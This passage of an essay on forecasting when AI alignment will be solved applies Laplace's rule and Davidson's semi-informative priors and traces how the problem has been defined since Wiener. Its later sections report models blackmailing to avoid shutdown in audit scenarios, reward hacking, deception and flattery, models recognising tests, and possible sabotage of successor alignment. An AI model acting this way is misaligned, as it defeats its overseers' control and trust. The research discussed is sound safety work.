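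The new version also makes the overestimate at the start worse. When T is 0, it gives a 100% chance of a solution within any period, however short. Sevilla and Erdil advise against using it when the record is much shorter than the forecast period. Alignment's 26-year record is long enough, but someone who thought in 2000 that the problem would take generations should still regard 27.8% as too high. For them, Sevilla and Erdil recommend Davidson's approach.

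### A test on 206 conjectures

Few people have checked whether such forecasts come true. Nuño Sempere, working with the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, began a test on mathematics, described in his blog post *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs* (2023). He started from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in mathematics as of 1 November 2022. He left out problems with too little information to trace, along with many about prime numbers, and found the approximate year each of the others was posed. He published the resulting 206 conjectures as *Math conjectures and their probabilities of survival* (2022).

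For each conjecture, Sempere used Laplace's rule with one-year trials to calculate the chance that mathematicians would settle it within three, five and ten years. His code, *Calculating the Laplace probability for unsolved mathematical conjectures*, then simulates each period 10,000 times and counts the conjectures solved in each run.

| Period from November 2022 | Average number solved | 90% interval | 98% interval |
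|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 10.7 | 6 to 16 | 4 to 18 |
| Five years | 17.2 | 11 to 24 | 9 to 27 |
| Ten years | 31.2 | 23 to 40 | 20 to 43 |

The three-year average is about 5% of the conjectures, which is the chance the rule gives a single conjecture that has been open for 54 years.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post objected to the one-year trials, arguing that counting in months would change all the results. Sempere answered with the example of a conjecture posed twenty years earlier. Its chance of being solved in the next year is 4.5% with yearly trials and, by his estimate, 4.8% with monthly ones. (It is 4.7% if the forecaster updates after each failed month.) The commenter had assumed that the conjectures were all new, in which case the objection would have been correct, and withdrew it.

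Sempere promised to count the solved conjectures after three, five and ten years. If the number fell outside a 99% interval, he would become more sceptical of applying the rule to arbitrary subjects. He would then test whether the time-invariant version did better, or whether adding a fixed number of imaginary trials to every record could fit the three-year count and predict the later ones.

The three years ended on 1 November 2025. By August 2026 Sempere's post contained no result and nobody else seems to have published a count, so the test provides no evidence yet for or against the rule.

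Sempere suggested a quicker test: take Wikipedia's list from 2015 and check how many of its problems mathematicians have since solved. But he had tired of the work by the time he finished the first dataset. A commenter pointed him to a similar list that the research group AI Impacts had compiled in 2014 and updated in 2020. Sempere found no conjecture on it that had been proved between those years, which he thought odd. If the list is complete, that is a poor result for the rule, but an incomplete update could also explain it.

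### Correlated conjectures

Even a finished count would be weaker evidence than 206 independent forecasts. Sempere's simulation treats the conjectures as independent, which is why the intervals in the table are narrow. Another commenter objected that the rates at which mathematicians solve different conjectures are correlated, which makes the experiment "a bit like a single draw". The number of mathematicians, their funding and their shared tools affect many conjectures at once. Sempere agreed, though he still expected to learn something from the result.

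Suppose that a good or bad period for mathematics could raise or lower every conjecture's chance of being solved by half. The expected number solved in three years would then be about 5 in a bad period and 16 in a good one. A count of 4 or 20 would be unremarkable, although both lie outside Sempere's 90% interval. An unusually high or low count might therefore reflect the state of mathematics in those three years, and a count near 11 could occur in a good period even if the rule is too optimistic.

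A count near 11 would also show only that the rule is right on average. It could still give hard conjectures too high a chance and easy ones too low a chance, the weakness that Caves pointed out in Gott's rule with his example of the dogs. Alignment also lies outside mathematics, and one commenter doubted that we could learn much about other subjects from the rule's success with conjectures. Another asked whether mathematicians had in any sense tried to square the circle every year from antiquity to 1882. If they hadn't, counting calendar years is a poor way to count trials even within mathematics.

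The next count is due in November 2027, and mathematicians may make unusually good progress before then. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* reports that AI systems have made rapid progress on unsolved mathematics since mid-2025, and that in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. If such systems settle many of the 206 conjectures at once, the total could rise well above 24 because of a single change in method, which nobody could have predicted from a count of past failures.

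## Semi-informative priors and their four inputs

Davidson encountered Laplace's overestimate of early success when forecasting AGI for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Its chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, had said in 2016 that transformative AI had a more than 10% chance of arriving within twenty years, so Davidson estimated the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 to allow a comparison. He counted failures from 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth launched AI research as a field. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failed years, and 16 remained until the end of 2036, so Laplace's rule gives 16/81, or about 20%.

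Davidson thought this too high. Under Laplace's rule, the failures so far are the only reason to doubt that somebody will build AGI next year. But a sensible person would already have had doubts in 1956, because ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Davidson kept Laplace's method but let the forecaster choose four inputs.

| Input | What it sets | Value in the Laplace forecast | Davidson's preferred values |
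|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (1/N) | How likely the first trial is to succeed | 1/2 | 1/1000 to 1/100, centred on 1/300 |
| Virtual successes (v) | How slowly failure lowers the estimate | 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Start date | When failures begin to count | 1956 | Mostly 1956, with some weight on later dates |
| Trial definition | What counts as one attempt | A calendar year | A calendar year, or a 1% increase in research effort or computing power |

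He calls the result a semi-informative prior, because common sense and the record of other technologies inform the four choices.

### The update rule

Davidson, like Laplace, assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance p of success. The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the forecaster's average over the possible values of p.

The simplest way to calculate how far failures lower this average is to imagine some trials that took place before the real ones. Laplace's uniform belief about p amounts to one virtual success and one virtual failure. Davidson allows v virtual successes and v(N − 1) virtual failures, so that successes make up 1/N of the total. Each real failure then adds one to the total and nothing to the successes. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is v/(vN + n), which simplifies to

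1/(N + n/v).

The forecaster's belief about p is a beta distribution, with a density proportional to p^(v − 1) × (1 − p)^(v(N − 1) − 1). Each failure multiplies the density by 1 − p, which produces another beta distribution. When v is 1 and N is 2, both exponents are zero, so the density is flat and the formula becomes Laplace's 1/(n + 2).

With one virtual success, the chance that the next trial fails is (N − 1 + n)/(N + n). When we multiply such fractions together for m trials in a row, each numerator cancels the denominator before it, leaving (N − 1 + n)/(N − 1 + n + m). The chance of a success within the next m trials is therefore

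m/(N − 1 + n + m).

For AGI, with N = 300, n = 64 and m = 16, this is 16/379, or 4.2%. Laplace's 20% comes from the same formula with N = 2. The two forecasters have seen the same 64 failures, and their answers differ almost fivefold because of what they believed in 1956. (Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the method, gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%, but that is the forecast that follows from 1/300. A first-trial probability of 4% would give a forecast of about 15%.)

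Before any trials, the formula gives a probability of one half when m is N − 1. A first-trial probability of 1/300 therefore gives AGI, as of 1956, an even chance of arriving within 299 years. Most people will find it easier to argue about this number of years than about the chance of success in a single year.

The table applies the formula to the running example, with one virtual success.

| First-trial probability | Chance of a solution in 2001 to 2010, judged at the start of 2001 | Chance of a solution in 2027 to 2036, after 26 failures | Median remaining wait after 2026 |
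|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 27% | 27 years |
| 1/50 | 16.9% | 11.8% | 75 years |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 7.4% | 125 years |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 3.0% | 325 years |
| 1/1000 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1,025 years |

### How much past failure matters

Twenty-six years of failure cut the Laplace forecaster's ten-year estimate from 91% to 27%, but they barely change the estimate of the forecaster who began at 1/300. Davidson illustrates this with a traveller who arrives in an unfamiliar country and sees no rain for ten days. If the traveller initially put the chance of rain on any given day at 1/2, the estimate falls to 1/12. If they began at 1/50, it falls only to 1/60.

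Evidence changes a belief only to the extent that it was surprising under that belief. At the start of 2001, someone who gave the first year a 1 in 300 chance of success would have put the chance of 26 straight failures at 299/325, or 92%, while someone using Laplace's rule would have put it at 1/27, or about 4%. With one virtual success and a first-year chance of 1 in N, it takes N failures to halve the estimate for the next year, so the first forecaster's estimate would not halve until 2300.

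A lower starting probability also has the same effect in the formula as a longer record of failure. A forecaster who began at 1/100 and has seen 26 failures holds the same beliefs as one who begins in 2027 at 1/126, and both will update in the same way afterwards. Choosing 1/300 over Laplace's 1/2 lowers the forecast as much as another 298 years of failure would.

Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is a good reason not to be confident that it will arrive very soon, but gives little reason to think it is a very long way off. The failure alone cannot justify a probability below about 5% for AGI by 2036. To go lower, someone would have to have believed before the research began that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

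With one virtual success, 26 years of failure limit the forecast for solving alignment between 2027 and 2036 to at most 10/36, or 28%, however easy the problem looked in 2000. A forecast below 5% also requires a first-trial probability below about 1/165. So someone who says that alignment is unlikely to be solved by 2036 because it has resisted for 26 years is relying mostly on an opinion about how hard the problem was to begin with.

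Davidson is also suspicious of Lindy-style inference. It would lead us to expect a month-old building to be demolished next month. We know most buildings last longer than that, and one month is too short to count against this knowledge. The inference becomes reasonable only when something has already lasted much longer than anyone expected.

### Virtual successes

Two forecasters can agree that the first trial has a 1 in 100 chance of success and differ in how sure they are of that figure. One may have watched researchers solve many similar problems at about that rate. The other may think the problem is either fairly easy or nearly hopeless, which averages out to 1 in 100. As with the mixture of easy and hard problems in the Lindy section, a run of failures should change the second forecaster's estimate much more.

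The number of virtual successes, v, represents this difference. A large v concentrates the belief about p around 1/N, while a small v spreads it towards 0 and 1. The first two columns of results in the table are Davidson's, for a first-trial probability of 1/100. The last column applies the same inputs to the running example.

| Virtual successes | Chance on the next trial after 50 failures | Chance on the next trial after 100 failures | Alignment solved in 2027 to 2036 |
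|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/600 | 1/1100 | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 1/200 | 1/300 | 6.0% |
| 1 | 1/150 | 1/200 | 7.4% |
| 10 | 1/105 | 1/110 | 9.3% |

Davidson chooses v by asking which of these changes looks reasonable. Someone who thought a yearly chance of 1 in 100 was about right shouldn't be very surprised by 50 failures, so he finds a fall to 1 in 600 much too large. A hundred failures are more surprising, since they would happen only 37% of the time if the chance were 1 in 100, so he finds a fall to 1 in 110 too small. He prefers v = 1, followed by v = 0.5. He expects readers' intuitions to differ somewhat from his, but he'd be surprised if many wanted a value far outside the range from 0.5 to 2.

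He credits the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed his work, with connecting this choice to reference classes. If a problem closely resembles a single group of past problems of similar difficulty, a forecaster can be confident about p and should use more virtual successes. If it loosely resembles several groups, each containing problems of widely varying difficulty, the forecaster should use fewer. Alignment seems closer to the second case.

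The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative to Laplace's uniform prior, has half a virtual success and half a virtual failure. It updates faster on early failures, so it gives alignment a 15% chance of being solved in 2027 to 2036, compared with Laplace's 27%, and AGI an 11% chance of arriving by 2036, compared with 20%. This reduces the error but doesn't remove its cause, because the first-trial probability is still one half. Davidson calculates that in 1956 the Jeffreys prior would have given AGI an 82% chance of arriving within ten years.

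Changing v also connects the framework to the hazard rates in the Lindy section. As v grows without limit, the forecaster stops learning from failure, and the chance of success per trial becomes a known constant. For finite v, the distribution approaches a power law with α = v once the number of failures is much larger than vN. One virtual success then gives the median version of the Lindy rule, and half a virtual success gives a median remaining wait of three times the problem's age.

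A forecaster who lowers v should usually raise the first-trial probability as well. Suppose someone thinks AGI had about an even chance of arriving within a century of work. With one virtual success, this implies a first-trial probability of 1/100 and a forecast of 8.9% for 2036. With half a virtual success, it implies roughly 1/50 and a forecast of 8.0%. Lowering v while keeping 1/100 would have reduced the forecast to 6.4%.

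### Start date and trial definition

Davidson defines the start date as the time before which failure is very weak evidence about the chance of success afterwards. How much this date matters depends on the first-trial probability. At 1/100, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the AGI forecast from 8.9% to 12%. At 1/1000, the forecast is 1.5% with either date.

Very early start dates make more difference if every year counts equally. Counting from 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since the first societies, lowers the forecast to about 0.2%, whatever the first-trial probability. Davidson considers this misleading, because it treats a year in the Bronze Age as an attempt equal to a year in the twentieth century. He tries weighting each year by world population, by economic growth or by technological progress in the leading countries. The seven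 millennia before 1956 then count as between 139 and 220 trials, and with a first-trial probability of 1/300 the forecast is about 3%, not far below the original 4.2%.

The last input is what counts as a trial. Davidson fixes the chance of success over a long period and works out the first-trial probability from that, which avoids the dependence on trial length that troubled Ada and Byron.

Suppose a forecaster thinks that alignment had a 10% chance of being solved in its first 20 years. With yearly trials, 20/(N − 1 + 20) must equal 10%, so N is 181. With monthly trials, 240/(N − 1 + 240) must equal 10%, so N is 2,161. The forecast for 2027 to 2036 is 4.6% with either trial length (10/216 for yearly trials and 120/2,592 for monthly trials).

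Defining trials by something other than calendar years does affect the answer. Davidson also tries counting each 1% increase in total researcher-years as a trial, or each 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system. Both quantities have been growing fast, so many trials fall between 2020 and 2036. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 rises from 4% with calendar years to 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computing power. Later sections discuss researcher-years for alignment.

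### Combining forecasts

Davidson gives each of these versions a starting weight, then adjusts the weights according to how well each version predicted the absence of AGI by 2020.

Averaging the forecasts with fixed weights gives inconsistent probabilities, as Davidson shows with an invented example. Alex gives a 50% chance that a red button makes a sound half the time and a 50% chance that it never makes one. He refuses to change these weights, so he gives each press a 25% chance of making a sound, even after several silent ones. This implies a 58% chance (1 − 0.75³) of hearing a sound within three presses, although he is also 50% sure that the button can never make one. Someone could offer him a set of bets that each look fair to him but together are certain to lose him money.

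The adjustment matters most when the starting beliefs are far apart. A forecaster might give equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 for alignment. The three forecasts for 2027 to 2036 average 10.2%. But 26 failures were quite unlikely under 1/10, so the weight on 1/10 falls from 33% to 13%, and the combined forecast drops to 6.2%.

For his central estimate, Davidson gives an initial weight of 30% to each of the three trial definitions and 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built. The result is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. His low estimate for 2036 is 1%, based on a first-trial probability of 1/1000 and no weight on computing power. His high estimate is 18%, based on a first-trial probability of 1/100, fast growth in research inputs and mostly late start dates. He describes both as quite extreme, since each combines several cautious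 or several aggressive choices.

### A constant chance of success

Four academics reviewed Davidson's full text: Hájek, Strasser, Robin Hanson and Joe Halpern. Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens by describing the ideal mathematical paper, which states its assumptions so clearly at the start that a trusting reader can skip the rest. In less ideal papers, he writes, the reader has to dig for assumptions scattered throughout. Davidson's final version, published three months later, has a table of the main inputs in its opening summary, but a reader still needs an appendix to find every weight behind the 8%.

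The most discussed assumption is that the chance of success is constant. It makes the first year more likely than any other to be the year of success, but nobody could have built AGI in 1957, because too many necessary steps remained. Davidson offers three replies and discusses the objection further in his response to Hájek and Strasser.

The simplest option is to move the start date to a time when success had become possible. He accepts that this is crude, because the chance of success would have risen gradually rather than jumped from zero.

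He also tested models in which researchers must complete several independent steps. The chance of success in these models starts very low, rises over several decades and then slowly declines. After 20 to 50 years of work, their estimates are within a factor of two of the simple framework's, if both give the same chance of success in the first century. The estimates are close because the forecaster knows only that at least one step remains, and there might be just one. This result supports the simple framework better for AGI, after 64 years of work, than for alignment, after 26 years, which is near the lower end of that range.

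Davidson's most general reply is that the trials are dispensable. With one virtual success, the framework gives the chance, judged before any work begins, that the first success comes on trial k:

(N − 1)/((N + k − 2)(N + k − 1)).

A forecaster can use this formula to express a belief about the total time or effort the problem will take, without assuming a series of trials with a fixed chance of success. Davidson argues that switching to any other reasonable distribution would change his AGI forecast by less than a factor of two, if it kept the same view of the problem's initial difficulty. He admits that this argument isn't watertight, and that without the trials there is no particular reason to choose this family of distributions.

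His comparison with a flat distribution, in which every year is equally likely to be the year of success, is weaker than he suggests. At a first-trial probability of 1/100, he gives the flat distribution a 16% chance of AGI by 2036, against 8.9% for his own. But 16% is the chance as of 1956. After 64 years of failure, only 36 of the hundred possible years remain, so the chance is 16/36, or 44%. At his central estimate of 1/300, the corrected figure is 6.8%, still within a factor of two of his 4.2%.

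For alignment in 2027 to 2036, the same comparison gives 3.6% under the flat distribution and 3.0% under Davidson's at 1/300, and 42% and 12% at 1/50. Davidson would reject the flat distribution here, because it makes sense only for someone confident that the problem will be solved by a known date, such as 2050. That is reasonable, but it also means that his framework does not suit a forecaster who has such a date in mind, as he acknowledges. For everyone else, the shape of the distribution matters little if they think the problem was hard at the outset, but a great deal if they think it was fairly easy.

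### The meaning of a first trial

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's guide, *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, called the prior "useless". The commenter objected that the "first trial" isn't clearly defined. Even if it were, they saw no sensible probability to give it and no reason that probability should be related to later trials.

A forecaster can choose a first-trial probability without estimating how likely the first year's work was to succeed. The complaint about the first trial is fair if we take the phrase literally, because it is hard to say what anyone did in 2001 that might have solved alignment. Davidson instead chooses his first-trial probabilities mainly by asking how likely success is over several decades of serious work. A first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to a 25% chance of success in the first hundred years, and people can at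 least compare that 25% with the record of other hard problems, as a later section does for alignment.

The complaint about later trials is harder to answer, because the first-trial probability is relevant to 2036 only if the forecaster assumes that p is the same then as in the first trial. If a new method changes the problem completely in 2030, a belief about its difficulty in 2001 may be a very poor guide to its difficulty afterwards.

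### Evidence of progress

Davidson leaves out evidence about how close researchers are to AGI and how fast they are progressing. He lists this as a weakness and says that for some people this evidence is the most important. Because the framework ignores the obvious shortcomings of current systems, its predictions for the next few years are too high.

As a partial remedy, he suggests treating the years in which success seems out of the question as if they had already passed without success. When he ruled out AGI before the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 fell from 8.0% to 4.6%. In the running example, with a first-trial probability of 1/100, the forecast for 2027 to 2036 is 10/135. Each year that a forecaster rules out subtracts one from the numerator and leaves the denominator unchanged, so ruling out 2027 to 2031 halves the forecast to 3.7%.

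Good news is harder to include, because the framework has no input for a forecaster's belief that today's alignment methods are nearly sufficient. Raising the first-trial probability would be wrong, since that input describes how the problem looked in 2000. With one virtual success, it also can't lift the forecast above 28%. A forecaster with this belief should raise the framework's answer by judgment, or abandon the framework if the evidence is good enough. Davidson gives the example of the next iPhone, whose release can be forecast without a prior if Apple has announced the date.

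A single percentage also doesn't show how firmly the forecaster holds it. One forecaster might be certain that alignment has a 1 in 126 chance of being solved each year, while another started at 1 in 100 and reached 1 in 126 after 26 years of failure. Both give the same chance for 2027, but after another hundred years of failure the first will still say 1 in 126 and the second will say 1 in 226. This difference may matter when deciding how much to spend on alignment research, because the second forecaster thinks it more likely that the problem is much easier or much harder than the average suggests. Averaging several versions into one headline figure, as Davidson does, hides still more of this uncertainty.

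### Unlikely events and changing targets

Davidson argues that the same method would not give the coming of the Messiah, or the discovery of the philosopher's stone, a respectable chance of happening by 2036, because the inputs would be different. People tried to turn lead into gold for many centuries, few work on it now, and a forecaster would start with a much higher probability that it can't be done. No serious scientific field has made it a central aim, whereas his main reason for giving AGI a first-trial probability as high as 1/300 was that a serious field does aim for it. This is a good defence of the formula, but it means that the forecast depends almost entirely on the forecaster's choice of inputs.

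That is a problem when the target is vague. Davidson asks whether he would have given similar forecasts for AGI, an AI chess grandmaster and superintelligent AI. He thinks his inputs would differ between targets that far apart, though only through subjective judgment, and might not differ at all between closer ones. He chose them by comparing AGI with "ambitious" technologies, and a slightly easier or harder version of AGI would be just as ambitious. The problem is worse for alignment. A method that keeps next year's models well behaved and a method that would work on a system far more capable than any human are both ambitious goals, and a forecaster working from that description could easily give them the same first-trial probability.

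## What counts as solving alignment, and when the problem was first posed

An elapsed-time prior forecasts the date of one event. For a mathematical conjecture the event is clear, because the statement stays the same until someone proves or refutes it. Alignment has no fixed statement. Since 1960 people have posed at least five versions of the problem, about different kinds of machine, and solving one would not always solve the others. A forecaster who counts 26 failed years has picked one version, and picking another would change both the event being forecast and the number of failed years.

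### From a warning to a research programme

The usual candidate for the first statement of the alignment problem is *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. Wiener noted that after 10 to 20 hours of play, checkers programs could already beat the people who wrote them. He warned that because machines act faster than people can follow, their makers may understand what a machine is doing only after the damage is done. A factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible could bankrupt an owner who realised six months too late that he should have stopped it. Wiener concluded that anyone who can't interrupt a machine had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

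Wiener's argument implies that a solution would require people to give machines exactly the purposes they want and to understand the machines quickly enough to step in, but he didn't spell out a solution or propose a research programme. He was pessimistic about keeping control as machines improved, and compared them with the clever Greek slaves who must often have dominated their Roman masters. His article ends by urging scientists to imagine where their new techniques might lead.

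So 1960 is the date of a warning, and probably few people tried to act on it in the following year. The warning's place in the history of alignment owes a lot to hindsight. A LessWrong post, *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, notes that some passages overlap strongly with later discussions of AI risk. Wiener himself credits the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler with the earlier prediction that machines might take control of mankind.

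The running example counts 2001 as its first failed year. That year, Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a nearly book-length attempt at a solution, for the Singularity Institute (later MIRI). Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that benefits people and doesn't harm them, and applied the term to every system advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, however far beyond human ability it goes. He therefore ruled out methods that work only while the AI has limited intelligence or false beliefs, because they would fail in the long run. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain an AI by force.

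Yudkowsky also described an ideal, a perfectly Friendly AI that would do the right thing in situations nobody had described to it, even if one of its programmers was wrong about what the right thing was. A "truly perfect" one would do so even if all of them were wrong, and would give them no justified cause for anxiety. He meant this as a way to think about the goal before making compromises, not as a standard an AI had to meet. He admitted that he had not yet said what Friendly behaviour is, and that twenty futurists would give twenty different answers.

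Three years later he revised that part of the target. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed, roughly, that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. He joked that the text would not be badly out of date until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, but a note beside the joke says that it took two days.

### Controlling a superintelligence

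The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) asked how people could control a machine far more intelligent than any human, and argued that they needed an answer before anyone built one. *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group's notes on the book's ninth chapter, explains that Bostrom divided the problem in two. The first part is getting developers to build what their sponsor wants, which is an old problem between employers and employees. The second part, which is new, is getting the AI to do what the developers want. Watching how the AI behaves isn't enough to solve this second part, because the AI could behave well until it was too powerful to stop.

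Bostrom's possible solutions include capability control, which limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. Reliably confining a superintelligence would therefore have solved at least part of his problem, though he thought people would eventually need motivation selection. Confinement would not have counted as Friendly AI, because Yudkowsky had assumed it would fail.

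*MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, which cites Bostrom's book, divided the problem differently, into topics such as how to specify values and how to design agents that tolerate their makers' errors. One heading in its closing discussion is "Toward a Formal Understanding of the Problem", so after more than a decade of work on the problem, MIRI apparently did not think anyone had stated it precisely.

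In slides for a talk, Bostrom (2017) listed three things to do now to make a good outcome more likely: solve intelligence, scalable control and AI governance. He then listed research topics, including adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model) and corrigibility (an AI's tendency to let people correct it). Researchers could test some of these on the systems they already had.

### Ordinary machine-learning systems

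In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) set superintelligence aside because they thought discussing extreme scenarios could become speculative and imprecise. They focused on accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They listed five problems and illustrated each with an office-cleaning robot.

| Problem | What the robot's designers would have to achieve |
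|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It doesn't knock over a vase to finish faster, although nobody has listed everything it must not disturb |
| Reward hacking | It doesn't disable its own vision so that it can't find any messes |
| Scalable oversight | It bins sweet wrappers but keeps lost phones, although people can only rarely check its choices |
| Safe exploration | It tries out new ways of mopping without putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
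| Distributional shift | It notices that habits learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory |

Researchers could solve these one at a time, for robots of modest ability, without learning how to handle a superintelligence. Nobody seems to regard the list as finished. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the problems with cases from real use and looks for aspects that the 2016 definitions miss. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Gleave (2025) reports that models in wide use still hack their rewards and deceive and flatter people, badly enough that companies have had to withdraw some versions.

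Much of today's work is on the version of the problem that concerns making the models companies sell behave as intended. This version has no founding document, but the end of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, is a reasonable date for it. Leike's essay *Alignment is not solved* describes how Anthropic measures progress. An AI auditor receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the model being tested can prevent only by harming people, and tries to make the model misbehave. Another AI then judges the result. Leike calls this method very imperfect but the best available.

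He reports that Anthropic's models improved a good deal by this measure between May and November 2025, and that OpenAI's and Google's did too. Most models earlier that year had been willing to blackmail people to avoid being discontinued. After Anthropic added some training data aimed at such behaviour, the rate fell to essentially zero in its September model and stayed there. Scores like these can be too favourable if a model recognises that it is being tested, and Hubinger sees signs that models are getting better at this. Leike's best guess is that this explains little of the improvement in Anthropic's models.

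Leike doesn't think that good scores would mean alignment was solved, because aligning superintelligence is still an open problem. But he proposes an easier target for his own field, which is to build a model that is as good at alignment research as his team and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. He argues that if people could find a way to align superintelligence, so could that model. A commenter doubts that such a model would be trustworthy enough, since copies of one model would tend to share the same errors of judgement, whereas scientists make different mistakes and so can catch one another's. Leike concedes that alignment research is a task whose results are hard to judge, and that his team made little progress on such tasks despite spending a good part of 2025 on them.

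### Whether current methods are nearly enough

Garriga-Alonso gives two main reasons for thinking that current methods will be enough. According to Transformer, the first is that no single new model will be powerful enough to take over, so AI companies can fail many times and learn from each failure, as bridge engineers do. The second is that an aligned model can help people supervise the next, slightly more capable one, and this can be repeated with each new model.

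Hubinger's 2025 post, to which Garriga-Alonso was replying, places alignment on a scale of difficulty drawn up by Chris Olah of Anthropic. The scale runs from trivial, through the steam engine and the Apollo programme, to P versus NP, an open problem in computer science. (*How hard a problem is alignment* uses the scale too.) Hubinger thinks alignment would be at the steam engine level or below if researchers only had to remove bad behaviour they can easily detect. He considers the Apollo level quite possible because the hard part hasn't begun. So far, a person has always been able to read what the model did and see that it was wrong.

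Much of the disagreement is about whether supervision will keep working. Garriga-Alonso cites an experiment in which non-experts, helped by AI, successfully supervised a stronger model. Another commenter replied that this works while people and AI are good at different things, and will probably stop once the AI is better at everything. Hubinger worries that a misaligned model could sabotage the research meant to align its successor, and he expects the gap in ability between successive models to grow. A researcher who worked on an index of AI capabilities disputed that the gap will grow, saying that gains look roughly constant on benchmark scales.

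Other researchers in Transformer's article differ over how low the risk has to be. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment makes no further progress. Stuart Russell, an AI professor, thinks aligned AI is possible but says companies must make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. Someone who accepts a 5% risk might say alignment is nearly solved, while Russell would say it is a very long way off, even if they agreed about every test result.

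The most extreme disagreement was in the comments under Hubinger's post. Hubinger had written that he would find it hard to choose between the extrapolated wishes of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, and those of an average person, but would probably pick the model's. A commenter replied that the model had come "not more than one millionth" of the way towards matching a typical person in this respect. Both were judging the model by something close to Yudkowsky's 2004 target, and an automated audit could not settle their disagreement.

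### A problem or a condition

*Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that alignment can't be solved the way a theorem can, for two reasons. First, people don't agree on whom an AI should be aligned to. Individual users, shareholders, majorities, developers and objective morality are all candidates, and they conflict. Second, people, AI systems and circumstances keep changing, so alignment would need constant upkeep, as a marriage or an alliance between countries does.

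One commenter replies that a system competent at all this managing and negotiating would itself be the solution. The commenter adds that researchers usually either exclude the question of whom to align to or assume that the target is something like objective morality. Another reader thinks alignment may be solvable in principle, but is 70% confident that AI companies are wrong to treat it purely as a machine-learning problem, because it also has philosophical parts.

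The first reply seems right for forecasting. Even if the upkeep never ends, somebody could still be the first to have a method that does it reliably, and that event would have a date. If no such method can exist, an elapsed-time prior doesn't apply. The useful quantity would then be the chance that alignment breaks down in a given year, which a forecaster would estimate by counting breakdowns.

Even an event with a clear date can be a poor proxy for a solution. The Metaculus question about OpenAI will resolve based on whether the company announces that it has solved the core challenges, so its answer depends partly on what the company is willing to announce.

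### What a moving target does to the count

Failures at an easier version of a problem also count as failures at a harder one, but not the other way around. A method that works on a superintelligence should also work on a cleaning robot, so each year in which nobody can reliably control the robot is also a year without a solution for superintelligence. But suppose that people tried and failed to design a Friendly superintelligence every year from 2001 to 2015. We could infer almost nothing from this about how hard it is to stop a cleaning robot from hacking its reward, since hardly anyone had tried to do that.

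Changing what counts as solving alignment can also remove successes from the record. Transformer recalls that in 2019 Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun were debating whether anyone could ever get AI to understand human values. The leading systems at the time learned by trial and error. AlphaGo Zero, for example, played millions of games of Go against itself. Researchers then began training models on huge quantities of human writing, and those models turned out to understand human values fairly well. Few people now list understanding human values among the problems of alignment. Yudkowsky had written in 2001 that an AI that fully understood the judgements people make about friendliness might need no compromises in its design.

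There is good reason not to count this as a solution, since an AI can understand what people want and not care. But it was a success on what leading researchers had considered an open question, and a record of 26 straight failures omits it. Any later list of open problems will omit it too, because such lists cover only what remains unsolved.

The omission makes a large difference to a forecast of further partial successes. If the record since 2000 contains one success of this size and 25 failed years, Laplace's rule gives a 47% chance of at least one more in 2027 to 2036, compared with 27% if the record contains only failures. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance is 14% instead of 7.4%. The 47% and 14% figures are for another advance on the same scale, and a forecast of a complete solution should still count 26 failures.

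### The effect of the start date

The table applies the semi-informative priors formula, with one virtual success, to each version of the problem. Counting starts the year after the date shown and runs through 2026.

| Start date | Version of the problem | Failed years | Chance of a solution in 2027 to 2036, 1/2 at first trial | 1/100 | 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Wiener's warning | 66 | 13% | 5.7% | 2.7% |
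| 2000 | Friendly AI (running example) | 26 | 27% | 7.4% | 3.0% |
| 2014 | Control of a superintelligence | 12 | 43% | 8.3% | 3.1% |
| 2016 | Five machine-learning problems | 10 | 48% | 8.4% | 3.1% |
| 2022 | Models in use | 4 | 67% | 8.8% | 3.2% |

The start date matters a great deal under Laplace's rule, where moving it from 1960 to 2016 shortens the median wait from 67 years to 11. It matters much less if the first-trial probability is low, because past failures then change the forecast little. The same move raises the ten-year forecast by less than three percentage points at 1/100 and by about half a point at 1/300.

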